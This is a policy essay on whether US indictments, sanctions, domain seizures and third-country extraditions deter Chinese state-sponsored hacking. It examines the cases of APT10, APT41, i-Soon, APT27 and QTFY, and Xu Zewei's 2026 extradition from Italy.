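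According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, Kevin Mandia of FireEye listed the threat of sanctions among the causes of the decline and thought all of them had contributed. The charges probably helped push the PLA out of much of its commercial hacking, since the dates fit and officials described a plausible chain of events. The threat of sanctions probably did more than the charges to produce China's 2015 promise. It is much more doubtful that China as a whole stole less, because the MSS was better at hiding its hacking.

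### APT10 as a test of the promise

On 20 December 2018, the Justice Department announced charges against two members of a group that researchers call APT10 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"). The MSS allegedly directed the group to target commercial secrets, among other things, both before and after the promise.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* names the defendants as Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Both worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin, and allegedly acted in association with the ministry's bureau in that city. Zhu was a penetration tester, someone who attacks networks to find their weaknesses, and allegedly hacked for the hacking group and recruited others. Zhang developed and tested the group's malware. According to the indictment, *USA v. Hua* (2018), the group's members worked in an office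 and hacked mostly during Chinese working hours.

Prosecutors described two campaigns. In the older one, which began around 2006, the group sent emails with attachments containing malware. One email, which appeared to come from a communications company, went to staff at a helicopter maker and had a subject line about antenna problems. The group broke into about 90 computers at technology companies and government agencies in at least 12 states and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. The victims included seven aviation, space or satellite companies and two NASA centres.

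The newer campaign, from about 2014, reached its targets through managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. A provider needs administrator access to its clients' machines, so a hacker who breaks into one provider can reach many clients. APT10 first installed malware disguised as ordinary operating system files on a provider's computers. It used the malware to steal administrators' passwords, then logged in to clients' systems with them, including machines where it had installed nothing. The group packed the files it wanted into encrypted archives, often moved them through another client's network before sending them out, and usually deleted the copies it had made.

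The group registered about 1,300 malicious internet domains for this campaign. Its victims, in at least 12 countries, included a global bank, three telecommunications or consumer electronics companies, a biotechnology company and a mining company. Separately, it took personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy staff.

FireEye's count can understate hacking done with these methods, because an intruder using a real administrator's password is hard to notice and one compromised provider can give as much access as dozens of separate break-ins. APT10 was breaking into providers in the same years that the number of detected break-ins fell to almost nothing.

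Good evidence suggests that APT10 kept hacking after September 2015. Prosecutors date both conspiracies from 2006 into 2018. They give few dates for individual thefts, but they allege that after a security firm published the group's domains in April 2017, the group switched to new domains and malware and kept breaking into networks. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* dates the attacks on service providers from at least 2016.

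The commercial purpose is harder to establish. Prosecutors charged conspiracy to hack computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft, but not economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. They named no Chinese company that received the files. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein inferred the purpose partly from the fact that many of the companies Chinese defendants had recently targeted were in industries that China's industrial plan was meant to promote. That is reasonable evidence, but some of those industries would also interest a military planner.

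Officials differed in how firmly they accused China of breaking its word. Rosenstein said that the activity violated the commitment. Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), the secretaries of state and homeland security, said the same day in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* only that they were "concerned" that it did. Britain, which had its own 2015 agreement with China, said that elements of the Chinese government were not upholding it, and considered commercial espionage "highly likely". Britain had never before publicly blamed part of the Chinese state for a hacking campaign.

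In *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018), the Australian Government also blamed the MSS and reminded China of a promise that China had repeated to Australia in 2017. Japan reported continuous APT10 attacks on its companies and universities, according to Security Boulevard's *'Five Eyes' Countries Attribute APT10 Attacks to Chinese Intelligence Service* (2018). According to Bund, the governments that supported the United States included those of at least six countries that APT10 had attacked. City A.M.'s *China rebuffs accusations of major cyber hacks on UK and US* reported that China called the accusations "slanderous" and urged Washington to withdraw the charges.

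All this made exposure more embarrassing than it had been in 2014, when the United States acted alone, but the expected penalty was smaller. The Trump administration considered financial sanctions on Chinese entities involved in the hacking, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks. If Chinese officials had worried in 2015 that sanctions would follow charges, they now had a reason to worry less.

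### The argument over failure

Eight days after the APT10 announcement, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) called the policy a "magnificent failure" in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. They conceded that secret operations or trade measures might be working alongside the charges out of public view. On the public record, though, they thought the policy had done China very little harm. Few defendants stood trial. The rest suffered some embarrassment and could not travel freely, while China gained commercial secrets worth billions of dollars and a vast store of information about Americans.

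They also pointed to thefts after the 2015 promise, including several incidents in the 2017 and 2018 indictments and part of the hack of the hotel group Marriott. APT10 is better evidence for their case than either Marriott or the US Trade Representative's investigation, which they also cite. Marriott is a weak example because the intruders took guests' passport numbers, which are more useful to a spy than to a rival hotel chain. The investigation is less conclusive than it appears. The Strategist found the investigation's evidence of commercial hacking after 2015 rather limited, with most of the incidents dating from earlier years.

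Goldsmith and Williams argue that indictments can make matters worse, because a government that announces enormous thefts and then punishes almost nobody shows other countries that its defences are poor and that it will not retaliate. They compare this to a government that responds to burglaries worth billions by proudly indicting a few of the burglars and prosecuting hardly any. Secret retaliation doesn't fix the problem, because third countries can't see it.

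Goldsmith and Williams's warning that indictments can reveal US weakness is plausible, but they cite no country that hacked the United States more because of an indictment. Silence would not necessarily hide the weakness either, since security firms and victims disclose many break-ins themselves. Bund adds that failing to respond signals that hacking has no predictable consequences. The danger Goldsmith and Williams describe is greatest when prosecutors disclose a theft that other countries did not know about and no penalty follows.

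Supporters of the charges don't claim that China stopped hacking. In a 2019 NPR report carried by GBH, Lewis said that "the Chinese hate the indictments" and called them a pain point. John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security division in 2014, argued that detailed charges make Western companies more careful about joint ventures in China. Over time, lost investment could hurt China more than embarrassment does. John Hultquist of FireEye valued the charges for giving targeted companies information they could use, a benefit that doesn't depend on deterring China.

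Carlin also said in FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019) that criminal action alone "was never the strategy", and he wanted sanctions on companies that profit from the theft. Goldsmith and Williams also considered sanctions a more forceful tool. Neither side thinks that charges alone can outweigh the value of the secrets, but they disagree about whether charges without other penalties are a useful first step or a display of weakness.

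A defender of the indictments in Harvard Law School's *Security Breach* compares hacking to homicide, which people still treat as a crime even though killings continue. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects charges to end all hacking. But homicide laws deter partly because killers often go to prison, and a hacker in Tianjin faces much less risk of that.

### Chinese hacking up to 2026

American officials believed that Chinese hacking had recovered from its post-2015 dip by the time of the NPR report, although they thought Beijing might not regard some of it as covered by its promise. The cases since then suggest that China's interest in American data and networks has not shrunk.

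In 2020 the Justice Department charged two more hackers who allegedly worked with the MSS. *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference* describes the alleged hacking as a sweeping global campaign. In March 2025 US authorities announced charges over years of theft from defence contractors and other American victims. NCIS's *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025) describes the alleged buyers as having ties to the Chinese government. QTFY, the contractor group in the 2026 advisory, allegedly kept working for the state while the United States was charging other contractors.

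Other operations went well beyond stealing files. Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that Microsoft and US intelligence agencies first identified publicly in 2023, broke into American critical infrastructure by using the networks' built-in tools, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending Against a Digital Storm*. In 2024 hackers inside American telephone companies apparently intercepted surveillance data meant for the police.

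Most of this hacking falls outside the 2015 promise. Breaking into a power network doesn't help Chinese companies compete, and data from telephone companies is a classic intelligence target. The theft of COVID-19 research in 2020, which prosecutors attribute to hackers working for the MSS, comes closer because it could have helped Chinese vaccine makers. But the government also had its own reasons to want that research during a pandemic. The record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that indictments make China more cautious about hacking in general. It is less clear whether they make China more likely to follow the narrower rule that Washington was trying to enforce.

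Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a more aggressive American response, wrote of a "marked increase" in Chinese hacking of the United States in *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026), but he gives no yearly count. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists 30 campaigns between 2012 and 2024 that the US government attributed to foreign states. The list can't show a trend, because it depends on which campaigns investigators discovered and which of those officials chose to attribute. The scale of the known operations makes it reasonably clear that Chinese hacking has increased, but there is no later figure to compare with FireEye's 70 and five.

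### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe how much China would have hacked if the United States had never charged anyone. Indictments could have deterred some hacking even if intrusions remain very common, since the hacking might otherwise have been worse. A drop in intrusions would not prove deterrence either, because Xi might have disciplined the PLA anyway.

Comparing the number of charges with the amount of hacking doesn't show whether charges deter China, because more hacking also gives prosecutors more to charge. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that the United States had brought 24 cases over hacking and influence operations linked to any foreign state, 16 of them after January 2017. Some had taken years to prepare, so a burst of charges may reflect hacking from long before. Rosenstein's figure that more than 90% of economic espionage cases over seven years involved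 China is also a poor measure of deterrence, because it gives China's share of cases rather than the amount of espionage, and that share depends on where the FBI looks.

Better data could narrow the dispute considerably. Security companies could pool their records and date each break-in from when it began instead of when the victim noticed it, following the same set of networks throughout. Researchers could then make three comparisons:

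- **American victims against others.** If American pressure caused the fall in 2014, break-ins should have dropped faster in the United States than elsewhere. FireEye has the figures for this but published only the totals. It did describe one group that apparently stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 and went on attacking targets in Taiwan, India and Japan, which is what deterrence would look like, though one group proves little.
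- **Units named in charges against units left out.** Later indictments named hackers from particular MSS bureaus at different times. If activity repeatedly fell at the named bureau and held steady at the others, a general reorganisation would be a poor explanation. Analysts would have to check that the hackers had not simply moved to another bureau.
- **Commercial theft against other spying.** The 2015 promise should have reduced the first without much affecting the second. This is the hardest comparison to make, because it requires knowing who used the stolen files.

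The most direct evidence of whether indictments deter the Chinese state would be the orders PLA hacking units received in the summer of 2014 and the reasons their commanders gave. The officials who spoke to the Washington Post knew or believed they knew of a review that Xi had approved. US intelligence agencies may therefore hold relevant evidence that they could summarise and declassify.

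## Whether indictments deter or hinder individual hackers and contractors

Charges could persuade a contractor to find other work even if they don't change Xi Jinping's mind. China's leaders weigh what stolen secrets are worth to the country, while an individual hacker earns a wage or a share of the proceeds and would personally serve any prison sentence. Contractors also have more choice than officers about whether to do this work. Hinck and Maurer write that one American aim has been to divide states from the outside hackers they use.

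### The hacker's calculation

Ignoring attitudes to risk, the prospect of charges should deter a hacker if:

B < (p × L) + T + F + N − S

- **B** is the benefit of hacking compared with the hacker's next best job. A skilled intruder could earn a legal living in computer security, so only the difference counts, along with any side profits and the safety of not having refused a request from the state.
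- **p** is the chance of ending up in US custody. It is low but not zero, as the extradition of the alleged hacker Xu Zewei in 2026 showed.
- **L** is the loss from a sentence, mainly years in prison.
- **T** is lost travel, which matters a lot to someone with a child at a foreign university, and hardly at all to someone who never planned to leave Sichuan.
- **F** is frozen assets. The US government can block property in the United States or in American hands, but not a flat in Chengdu.
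- **N** is lost anonymity. Hinck and Maurer suggest that security services may not want to hire a hacker again once the name is public. Exposure can spread to colleagues too. After Western governments named several Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, an investigative group used the names to find a list of 305 suspected operatives in vehicle registration records.
- **S** is status gained at home. An FBI wanted poster is a kind of professional reference, so it makes hacking more attractive to some people.

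Most of these harms occur only once. After prosecutors publish the charges, the defendant has lost their anonymity and can no longer safely holiday in Europe, and further hacking adds little to the damage. An indictment may therefore deter the person it names less than it deters colleagues who still have something to lose.

Small penalties can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to deter. Hinck and Maurer cite an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for lateness. A contractor who learns that the usual penalty is a travel restriction might similarly accept the restriction and keep hacking.

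### APT41: spying and stealing game currency

In September 2020 the Justice Department unsealed three indictments against seven men over intrusions that researchers attributed to APT41. The group hacked both for the Chinese state and for personal profit.

| Indictment | Defendants | Counts | Alleged scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Zhang Haoran and Tan Dailin, in China | 25 | Breaking into technology companies, and into video game companies to create and sell in-game currency |
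| August 2020 | Jiang Lizhi, Qian Chuan and Fu Qiang, of the Chinese company Chengdu 404 | 9 | Running the company through a pattern of hacking crimes |
| August 2020 | Wong Ong Hua and Ling Yang Ching, of the Malaysian company Sea Gamer Mall | 23 | Working with Zhang, Tan and other hackers to profit from break-ins at game companies |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* reports more than 100 victims, including software companies, telecommunications providers, universities, think tanks and Hong Kong democracy activists. The Chengdu 404 defendants allegedly broke into government networks in India and Vietnam and tried to break into British ones.

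Some of the hackers' methods were sophisticated. In a supply chain attack, they altered a software company's code to make its customers easier to break into. They also hid instructions for their malware in ordinary-looking web pages, known as "dead drops". At other times they used publicly known tools and software flaws.

A government might well want access to Indian ministries or Hong Kong activists, but it has no obvious use for video game currency, which Zhang and Tan allegedly sold for profit. They also allegedly used their access to game companies' networks to sabotage rival groups running the same fraud. The Chengdu 404 defendants allegedly attacked a charity that fights global poverty with ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Prosecutors also alleged that the hackers used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency.

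One of the Chinese defendants allegedly boasted of connections to the MSS. Michael Sherwin, the acting US attorney in Washington, said some of them believed that their association with China gave them "free license to hack and steal across the globe". If that is right, working for the state made crime less risky and more profitable, because official protection lowers the chance of arrest and access gained on a state job can be reused for private theft.

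SC Magazine reported that Jeffrey Rosen, then the deputy attorney general, did not expect China to help catch the five men there. He also said that investigation and prosecution alone were "not enough to make the Internet safer". That month the FBI used court warrants to seize hundreds of accounts, servers, domain names and dead-drop pages. Microsoft built technical measures to keep the group out of victims' systems, and other companies closed accounts. The FBI also sent selected companies technical details to help them defend themselves.

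Wong and Ling did not have China's protection. Malaysian police arrested them in Sitiawan on 14 September 2020 at Washington's request. Both soon resigned from their company and agreed to face the charges in the United States, according to The Star's *SEA Gamer Mall's executives resign, agree to extradition* (2020). Free Malaysia Today's *Two facing hacking charges in US to remain in prison* (2020) reported that a Malaysian court refused them bail that December, ruling that courts should not grant it in extradition cases.

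They then challenged the extradition law. In 2023 Malaysia's High Court struck down two of the law's provisions, one of which gave the home minister power over extraditions. The Court of Appeal unanimously restored both in July 2024, reasoning that the minister's role does not interfere with the courts' power to judge because an extradition hearing is not a trial. Free Malaysia Today's *Home ministry wins appeal to reinstate provisions under extradition law* (2024) gives the next hearing in the extradition case as 30 August 2024, almost four years after the arrests. No news of the pair's surrender or release seems to have followed.

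The Malaysian case shows that L can begin well before any sentence, because a defendant can sit in a foreign prison while the lawyers argue. Hinck and Maurer describe a similar case, the Russian hack of Yahoo, for which US prosecutors charged two intelligence officers and two criminal hackers. Canadian police arrested one of the hackers, Karim Baratov, and he later received a five-year sentence in the United States. In both cases the risk of arrest fell on hired or allied criminals living outside the country that sponsored the hacking.

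APT41 was breaking into US state government networks again about eight months after the charges. Mandiant reported in March 2022 that the group had breached at least six state governments between May 2021 and February 2022, partly through a flaw in a program that officials use to track animal health. Mandiant tracked the group by its tools and habits, so its findings do not establish whether any of the five men in China took part. But the charges clearly did not deter all their colleagues, and the group replaced whatever it had lost in the seizures.

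### i-Soon, APT27 and the price of an inbox

In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 more people in China. Ten of them were connected to i-Soon, a hacking company. The other two, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, allegedly belonged to a group that researchers call APT27.

i-Soon seems to have operated like an ordinary business. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, the company earned tens of millions of dollars between about 2016 and 2023, and at times employed more than 100 people. Its main customers were at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They paid about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox i-Soon broke into. The charged employees included the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the sales director.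 The other two defendants were police officers who allegedly directed some of the hacking.

i-Soon also sold software, including a password-cracking program and a tool for taking over Twitter accounts and monitoring opinion abroad. It gave police officers lessons in hacking for themselves. Its alleged victims included the US Defense Intelligence Agency, the New York State Assembly, a large American religious organisation, two New York newspapers and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia.

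i-Soon did some of this work to order. In other cases its employees broke in first and then offered the data to one bureau after another. This speculative hacking complicates the idea that the state controls its contractors, because nobody in government had to ask for a particular theft. It may also be easier to deter, since a company that picks its own targets can avoid American ones if they bring too much trouble, which a company with an order from the MSS can't easily do.

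Zhou was more of a middleman. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* describes him as a data broker who had sold stolen files and access to hacked networks since at least 2018. In 2020 he appeared to be working from a list of data to acquire, which covered telecommunications records, border crossings and data on public servants, in Russia as well as the West. Treasury officials thought the list almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence. Yin, a former employee of Zhou's company, Shanghai Heiying, supplied some of what he sold. Yin was also involved in the 2024 break-in at the Treasury.

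CyberScoop reported that the alleged APT27 attacks ran from 2011 to late 2024, and that US authorities seized internet domains linked to Yin and a server linked to Zhou. The State Department offered up to $2 million each for information leading to their arrest or conviction. SecAlerts, a security news service, reported a separate reward of up to $10 million in connection with the i-Soon announcement. Rewards slightly raise the probability of arrest, because an acquaintance who hears that a defendant is going on holiday to Thailand has a financial reason to tell the FBI. They may also make defendants trust fewer people.

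The sanctions froze any property that Zhou or Shanghai Heiying had under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from most dealings with them. Foreign banks that handle their money also risk penalties. The sanctions probably matter more to a company owner with international customers than to a salaried hacker.

A rough estimate shows how small p × L can be for an i-Soon employee. Prosecutors publicly charged eight employees of a company that at times had more than 100, so the chance of being charged was about 8% at most. Multiplying that by Hinck and Maurer's 6% arrest rate, which covers defendants from all countries, gives about 0.5%. The maximum sentences for the two i-Soon charges add up to 25 years, and 0.5% of that is a little over six weeks. The true figure is lower for someone who never leaves China, and few defendants receive the maximum, but sealed charges would raise the estimate.

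Naming the defendants may not have added much either. Several of their names and conversations had been public since February 2024, a year before the charges, when someone posted a large cache of i-Soon's internal files online.

i-Soon's growth is also evidence about deterrence. While it was hiring, US prosecutors charged employees of three other Chinese contractors: Boyusec in 2017, the company behind the APT10 defendants in 2018 and Chengdu 404 in 2020. If those cases had frightened off recruits or customers, i-Soon should have struggled to find either. It is possible that charges raised the wages it had to pay, or turned away some talented people who wanted careers abroad. But they did not dry up the market.

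Boyusec is the best example of a contractor damaged by criminal charges. Hinck and Maurer note that it disbanded within a month of the indictment. Prosecutors had not accused the Chinese government of sponsoring it, which made it easy for officials to let the company close. Its closure is better evidence of disruption than of deterrence, because the people who worked there could have kept hacking.

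### Can disgrace deter where prison does not?

With so little risk of prison, most of any deterrent effect has to come from the other terms. Nguyen argues that it comes from informal sanctions, the disapproval and exclusion that people suffer outside a courtroom. An indictment publicly labels the hacker a criminal outcast, and how much that hurts depends on why the person hacks:

- Status-seekers want prestige for themselves or their country. The label takes away the very thing they were after, so it should deter them most directly.
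- Thrill-seekers enjoy the break-in. The label does not spoil the fun, but it can outweigh it.
- Profit-seekers want money, which a bad reputation in the United States does not take away. Charges tend not to deter them.

Nguyen classifies Unit 61398 as status-seeking, arguing that China's leaders treat scientific and business success as marks of national prestige. The profit-seeking example is the Lazarus Group, which steals to raise revenue for North Korea and was not deterred by charges. The thrill-seekers are two Iranians charged in November 2018 over SamSam, a ransomware campaign that hit Atlanta's city government, hospitals and the port of San Diego. Nguyen finds that their attacks stopped as soon as the charges became public.

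SamSam is the most striking of the three cases because the effect was so quick, but it is also the easiest to dispute. The hackers demanded payment in Bitcoin, which strongly suggests a profit motive. Hinck and Maurer add that the US Treasury used the case to sanction two other Iranians and published their Bitcoin wallet addresses, so the gang may have stopped because collecting ransoms had become harder. Researchers who judge motive partly from behaviour may also label hackers thrill-seekers because they stopped. A stricter test would classify hackers' motives in new cases before anyone knew how they responded to indictment.

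i-Soon sold inboxes by the piece, and APT41 members sold game currency. Nguyen's argument correctly predicts that charges would do little to stop such profit-seeking contractors. Nguyen also finds that Chinese hackers moved from seeking status towards seeking profit, and treats the shift as a sign that charges had made status-driven hacking less acceptable. If that is right, the United States would face more of the hackers whom charges deter least.

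The deterrent effect of being labeled a criminal also depends on whether the people around a hacker accept the label. Foreign employers and universities might shun a man on an FBI poster, but his colleagues in Chengdu may congratulate him. An indictment could therefore raise or lower his status, and surveys of Chinese security professionals would be better evidence of this effect than American court records.

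Nguyen also worries that imposing sanctions too early can weaken an indictment, because the threat of sanctions deters hackers and one who has already been sanctioned has nothing more to fear. In March 2025 the United States sanctioned Zhou on the day it unsealed the charges. The Treasury argues that sanctioned hackers still have a reason to stop, because it can take them off the sanctions list if they change their behaviour. Removal is a modest reward, however, for a hacker who keeps no money abroad.

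### Disrupting a hacking group without charging anyone

Disruption does not depend on what hackers want or fear. On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two platforms belonging to the contractor group QTFY. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) identifies the group's employer as a Nanjing company and lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the victims.

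The QScan platform searched the internet for poorly protected devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them automatically. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through those devices, so an attack from Nanjing might seem to come from a house near the victim. According to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026), QTFY exploited devices in more than 130 countries. QTFY's programmers had written the seized domains directly into both platforms, which needed them to communicate and to check who was logging in. Seizing the domains therefore disabled both platforms at once.

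The announcement does not appear to have included charges against anyone. Investigators had to persuade a judge that the domains were tools of a crime, which they could do without naming a defendant. The seizure's effect did not depend on charges, though sealed ones may exist, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, promised that such hackers would be "stopped and prosecuted".

It is unclear how long that effect will last. QTFY's programmers presumably still have the code and could rewrite it to use new domains and infect new devices, so disruption has to be repeated to keep delaying them. The FBI had been investigating the group's infrastructure since 2018, but the hacking continued until 2026, so the platforms were in use for years before they were shut down. Operations in 2024 broke up networks of hijacked devices used by other Chinese groups, but QTFY evidently kept its own running.

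Just Security's *Disrupt, Don’t Indict*, an essay that followed the 2020 Equifax charges, makes the case for putting the effort there instead. Its main arguments are these:

1. States should answer for what they order. Countries do not charge enemy soldiers with murder for fighting, and charging military hackers sets a precedent that other governments could use against American ones.
2. A press release can name hackers, and sanctions can punish them, without the months of work that an indictment takes. The government can also keep more of its sources secret.
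3. Once indictments become routine, a major attack that brings none may look like one the United States could not solve.
4. Prosecutors have limited time, and would use it better on criminals who do not work for a state.

The essay favours quick retaliation, including operations by US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, which once temporarily cut a Russian propaganda organisation's internet access. It concedes that such operations could spread malware by accident, harm bystanders or set off a cycle of revenge.

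The argument about prosecutors' time is the strongest, since they could use the hundreds of hours spent on a soldier who will never leave China to pursue someone the police could arrest. The comparison with soldiers works for Unit 61398 but much less well for contractors. Nobody ordered Zhang and Tan to steal game currency, and i-Soon's staff chose some of their own targets. According to the essay, prosecutors should pursue private criminals, and hackers like these partly fit that description. Investigators may not know how much of the work was private until they have built most of the case.

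Indictments and takedowns also complement each other. The APT41 investigation led to charges against seven defendants, two arrests and the seizure of hundreds of accounts and servers. Hinck and Maurer, who call their approach "persistent enforcement", compare it to policing organised crime, where the police keep cutting into the profits and make arrests when they can. They think the threat of exposure may also force hackers to take more precautions, which slows them down even if they never consider quitting. On that view, the 2026 takedown makes the hackers rebuild, and an indictment of QTFY's staff would also make them consider where they can safely travel.

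## Arrest in a third country

US agents cannot make arrests in Italy or China, but Italian police can arrest a hacker on their behalf. Italy has an extradition treaty with the United States, as do most European countries that Chinese tourists visit. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, an IT manager from Shanghai, after he flew to Milan with his wife. By the following April he was in a federal jail in Houston, accused of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security.

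### From secret charge to handover

An arrest like this usually takes five steps:

1. A US court issues an arrest warrant and keeps the charge sealed, so the suspect has no particular reason to stay at home.
2. US officials alert other countries. Interpol, the organisation through which national police forces share information, can send all its members a "red notice" asking them to find and hold someone. China is a member, so a message to a few chosen countries is safer if the suspect works for the MSS.
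3. Police in the third country make a provisional arrest before the full extradition papers arrive. The treaty sets a deadline for the papers, commonly 45 or 60 days, after which the suspect can go free.
4. A court decides whether the law allows extradition. Judges check that the police have the right person and that the alleged acts would be crimes in both countries, a test called dual criminality. They also look for legal bars, such as the exception that many treaties make for political offences. They do not decide whether the suspect is guilty.
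5. A minister decides whether to hand the suspect over. Ministers can usually refuse even if the court has agreed.

The Italian Ministry of Justice (2026) gave parliament the dates for an unrelated US extradition request. On 30 July 2025, the US asked for a provisional arrest, and on 17 September the minister sent the extradition request to the appeal court in Bologna. The court approved the request in December, and Italy's highest court confirmed the decision on 28 January 2026, six months after the first request.

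Dual criminality requires the suspect's conduct to be a crime in both countries, even if they name the offence differently. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Italy too, so most hacking charges should meet this requirement easily. Charges based on American foreign policy meet it less easily. In December 2024 Italian police arrested Mohammad Abedini, an Iranian engineer whom the United States accused of supplying drone technology to Iran, at the same Milan airport where they later arrested Xu. The justice minister had Abedini freed within a month, partly on the ground that breaching US sanctions had no equivalent in Italian law. Iran had arrested an Italian journalist three days after Abedini's arrest and released her shortly before he went free, so the law was probably not the only reason for his release.

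These rules may help explain the charges against Xu. US prosecutors say he stole research for a foreign intelligence service, but they charged him with fraud, identity theft and computer intrusion, not economic espionage. Courts in many countries treat spying as a political offence, and charging ordinary crimes gives the defence less room to argue that the case is political. Adding an espionage charge after extradition would be hard, because under the "rule of specialty" a country can normally try an extradited person only for the offences covered by the extradition.

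Italian judges sometimes refuse US extradition requests. *Italian court blocks Lee Gilley's extradition over sentencing concerns* (Hartmann, 2026) reports one such refusal, in the case of a man wanted in Texas for the capital murder of his pregnant wife. Hacking charges don't carry the death penalty, so one of the most common European objections to extradition doesn't apply.

### The allegations against Xu

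The Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant* describes Xu as an employee of Shanghai Powerock Network, one of many companies that allegedly hacked for the Chinese government. Officers in the MSS's Shanghai bureau allegedly gave him his orders. On 19 February 2020, he told one of them that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. Three days later, the officer told him to target the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists who were studying COVID-19. Xu later confirmed that he had copied the mailboxes.

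From late 2020, according to prosecutors, Xu and a second man, Zhang Yu, exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which organisations use to run their email, as part of a campaign known as Hafnium. After breaking into a server, the hackers installed a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control the machine remotely. Fixing the flaw does not remove the web shell, and hundreds were still on American computers at the end of March 2021. That April, more than two years before it charged Xu, the Justice Department got a court's permission to clean up those machines itself.

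The FBI says the campaign targeted over 60,000 American organisations and broke into more than 12,700 of them. One alleged victim was a law firm with an office in Washington. The hackers searched its mailboxes for information on US policymakers, using terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". This looks like ordinary intelligence work, and the search terms suggest that the MSS wanted to know what Americans had learned about it.

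Prosecutors connect Xu to the state more closely than they connected the APT10 defendants, because they give dates for particular instructions and his replies. In *Chinese hackers vulnerable to U.S. arrest if they travel, FBI official says*, Vicens (2026) reports that FBI official Brett Leatherman said China's market in hired hackers had "gotten out of control" and gave its users a form of plausible deniability. If the messages are genuine, they leave little room for such deniability in this case.

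### Nearly ten months in Italy

A Texas grand jury indicted Xu in November 2023, and the court kept the indictment sealed for 20 months. Italian police arrested him on 3 July 2025 as he left a flight from Shanghai. Il Sole 24 Ore's *33-year-old Chinese arrested at Malpensa for computer espionage on US warrant* reports that a Milan judge approved the arrest the next day and sent him to prison, reasoning that he might well flee because he had just landed and had no ties to Italy, and that the authorities seized his phone to look for evidence. An arrest abroad can therefore supply some of the evidence that Chinese police would otherwise have had to collect, but only what the suspect is carrying.

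Milan's appeal court approved the extradition in January 2026, and the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, rejected a defence petition on 16 April, according to ANSA's *Italy extradites Chinese ‘hacker’ to the United States*. The decision then passed to the government. Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government decided to extradite him.

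Italy handed Xu over on 25 April. His lawyers learned of it from press reports and a call to the prison in Pavia, and two days later they still did not know where he was, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Software piracy, Italia will extradite a Chinese citizen wanted by the US* (2026). If their account is right, they had no chance to challenge the minister's decision one last time.

### Mistaken identity and "long-arm jurisdiction"

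Xu says the police have the wrong man. Malay Mail (2025) reported that his lawyer argued that his surname is common in China and that his phone had been stolen in 2020. Xu also suggested to the Milan court that someone might have hacked and used his account. According to Decode39, he described himself as just a technician at GTA Semiconductor. His job in 2025 doesn't contradict the charges, since prosecutors say he worked at Powerock during the hacking in 2020 and 2021.

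Xu is arguing both that a different Xu did the hacking and that someone else was using his accounts. Photographs, birth dates or passport records could clear him on the first argument. The second would require prosecutors to show who was using the accounts, which is much harder. The stolen phone supports only the second argument, and perhaps only slightly. The alleged reports to the MSS began in February 2020, so a theft later that year could not explain them, and a thief would have had to keep impersonating Xu to intelligence officers into 2021. The Italian courts did not have to settle this, because extradition judges leave disputes about guilt to the trial.

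China objected to both the charges against Xu and his extradition from Italy. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fabricating charges through political manipulation" and urged Rome to correct its mistake (Parodi and Balmer, 2026, *Italy extradites suspected Chinese hacker wanted by US authorities*). After Xu's arrest in 2025, another spokesperson had said that China opposes the extradition of its citizens through third countries and accused the United States of "abusing long-arm jurisdiction".

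The complaint about jurisdiction is weak in this case. The university's computers were in Texas, and many countries, including China, claim the right to punish crimes that harm them at home. Italy was also using its own authority over someone on its soil. The charge of political manipulation is harder to assess from outside. Prosecutors choose which hackers to pursue, and US officials publicised the arrest as a message to China, but neither fact has much bearing on whether Xu broke into the university.

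### The case in Houston

Xu pleaded not guilty on 27 April 2026, according to Cluley's *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (2026). (Silk Typhoon is Microsoft's newer name for Hafnium.) The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy* says he would stay in custody at least until a hearing on 30 April. By early December 2026, there had been no public report of a trial or verdict.

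He faces nine counts. The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US* gives the maximum sentence as 77 years, but the Justice Department's maximums for each count add up to 97. Neither number is a good forecast of his sentence, because federal judges rarely impose the maximum on every count to be served consecutively.

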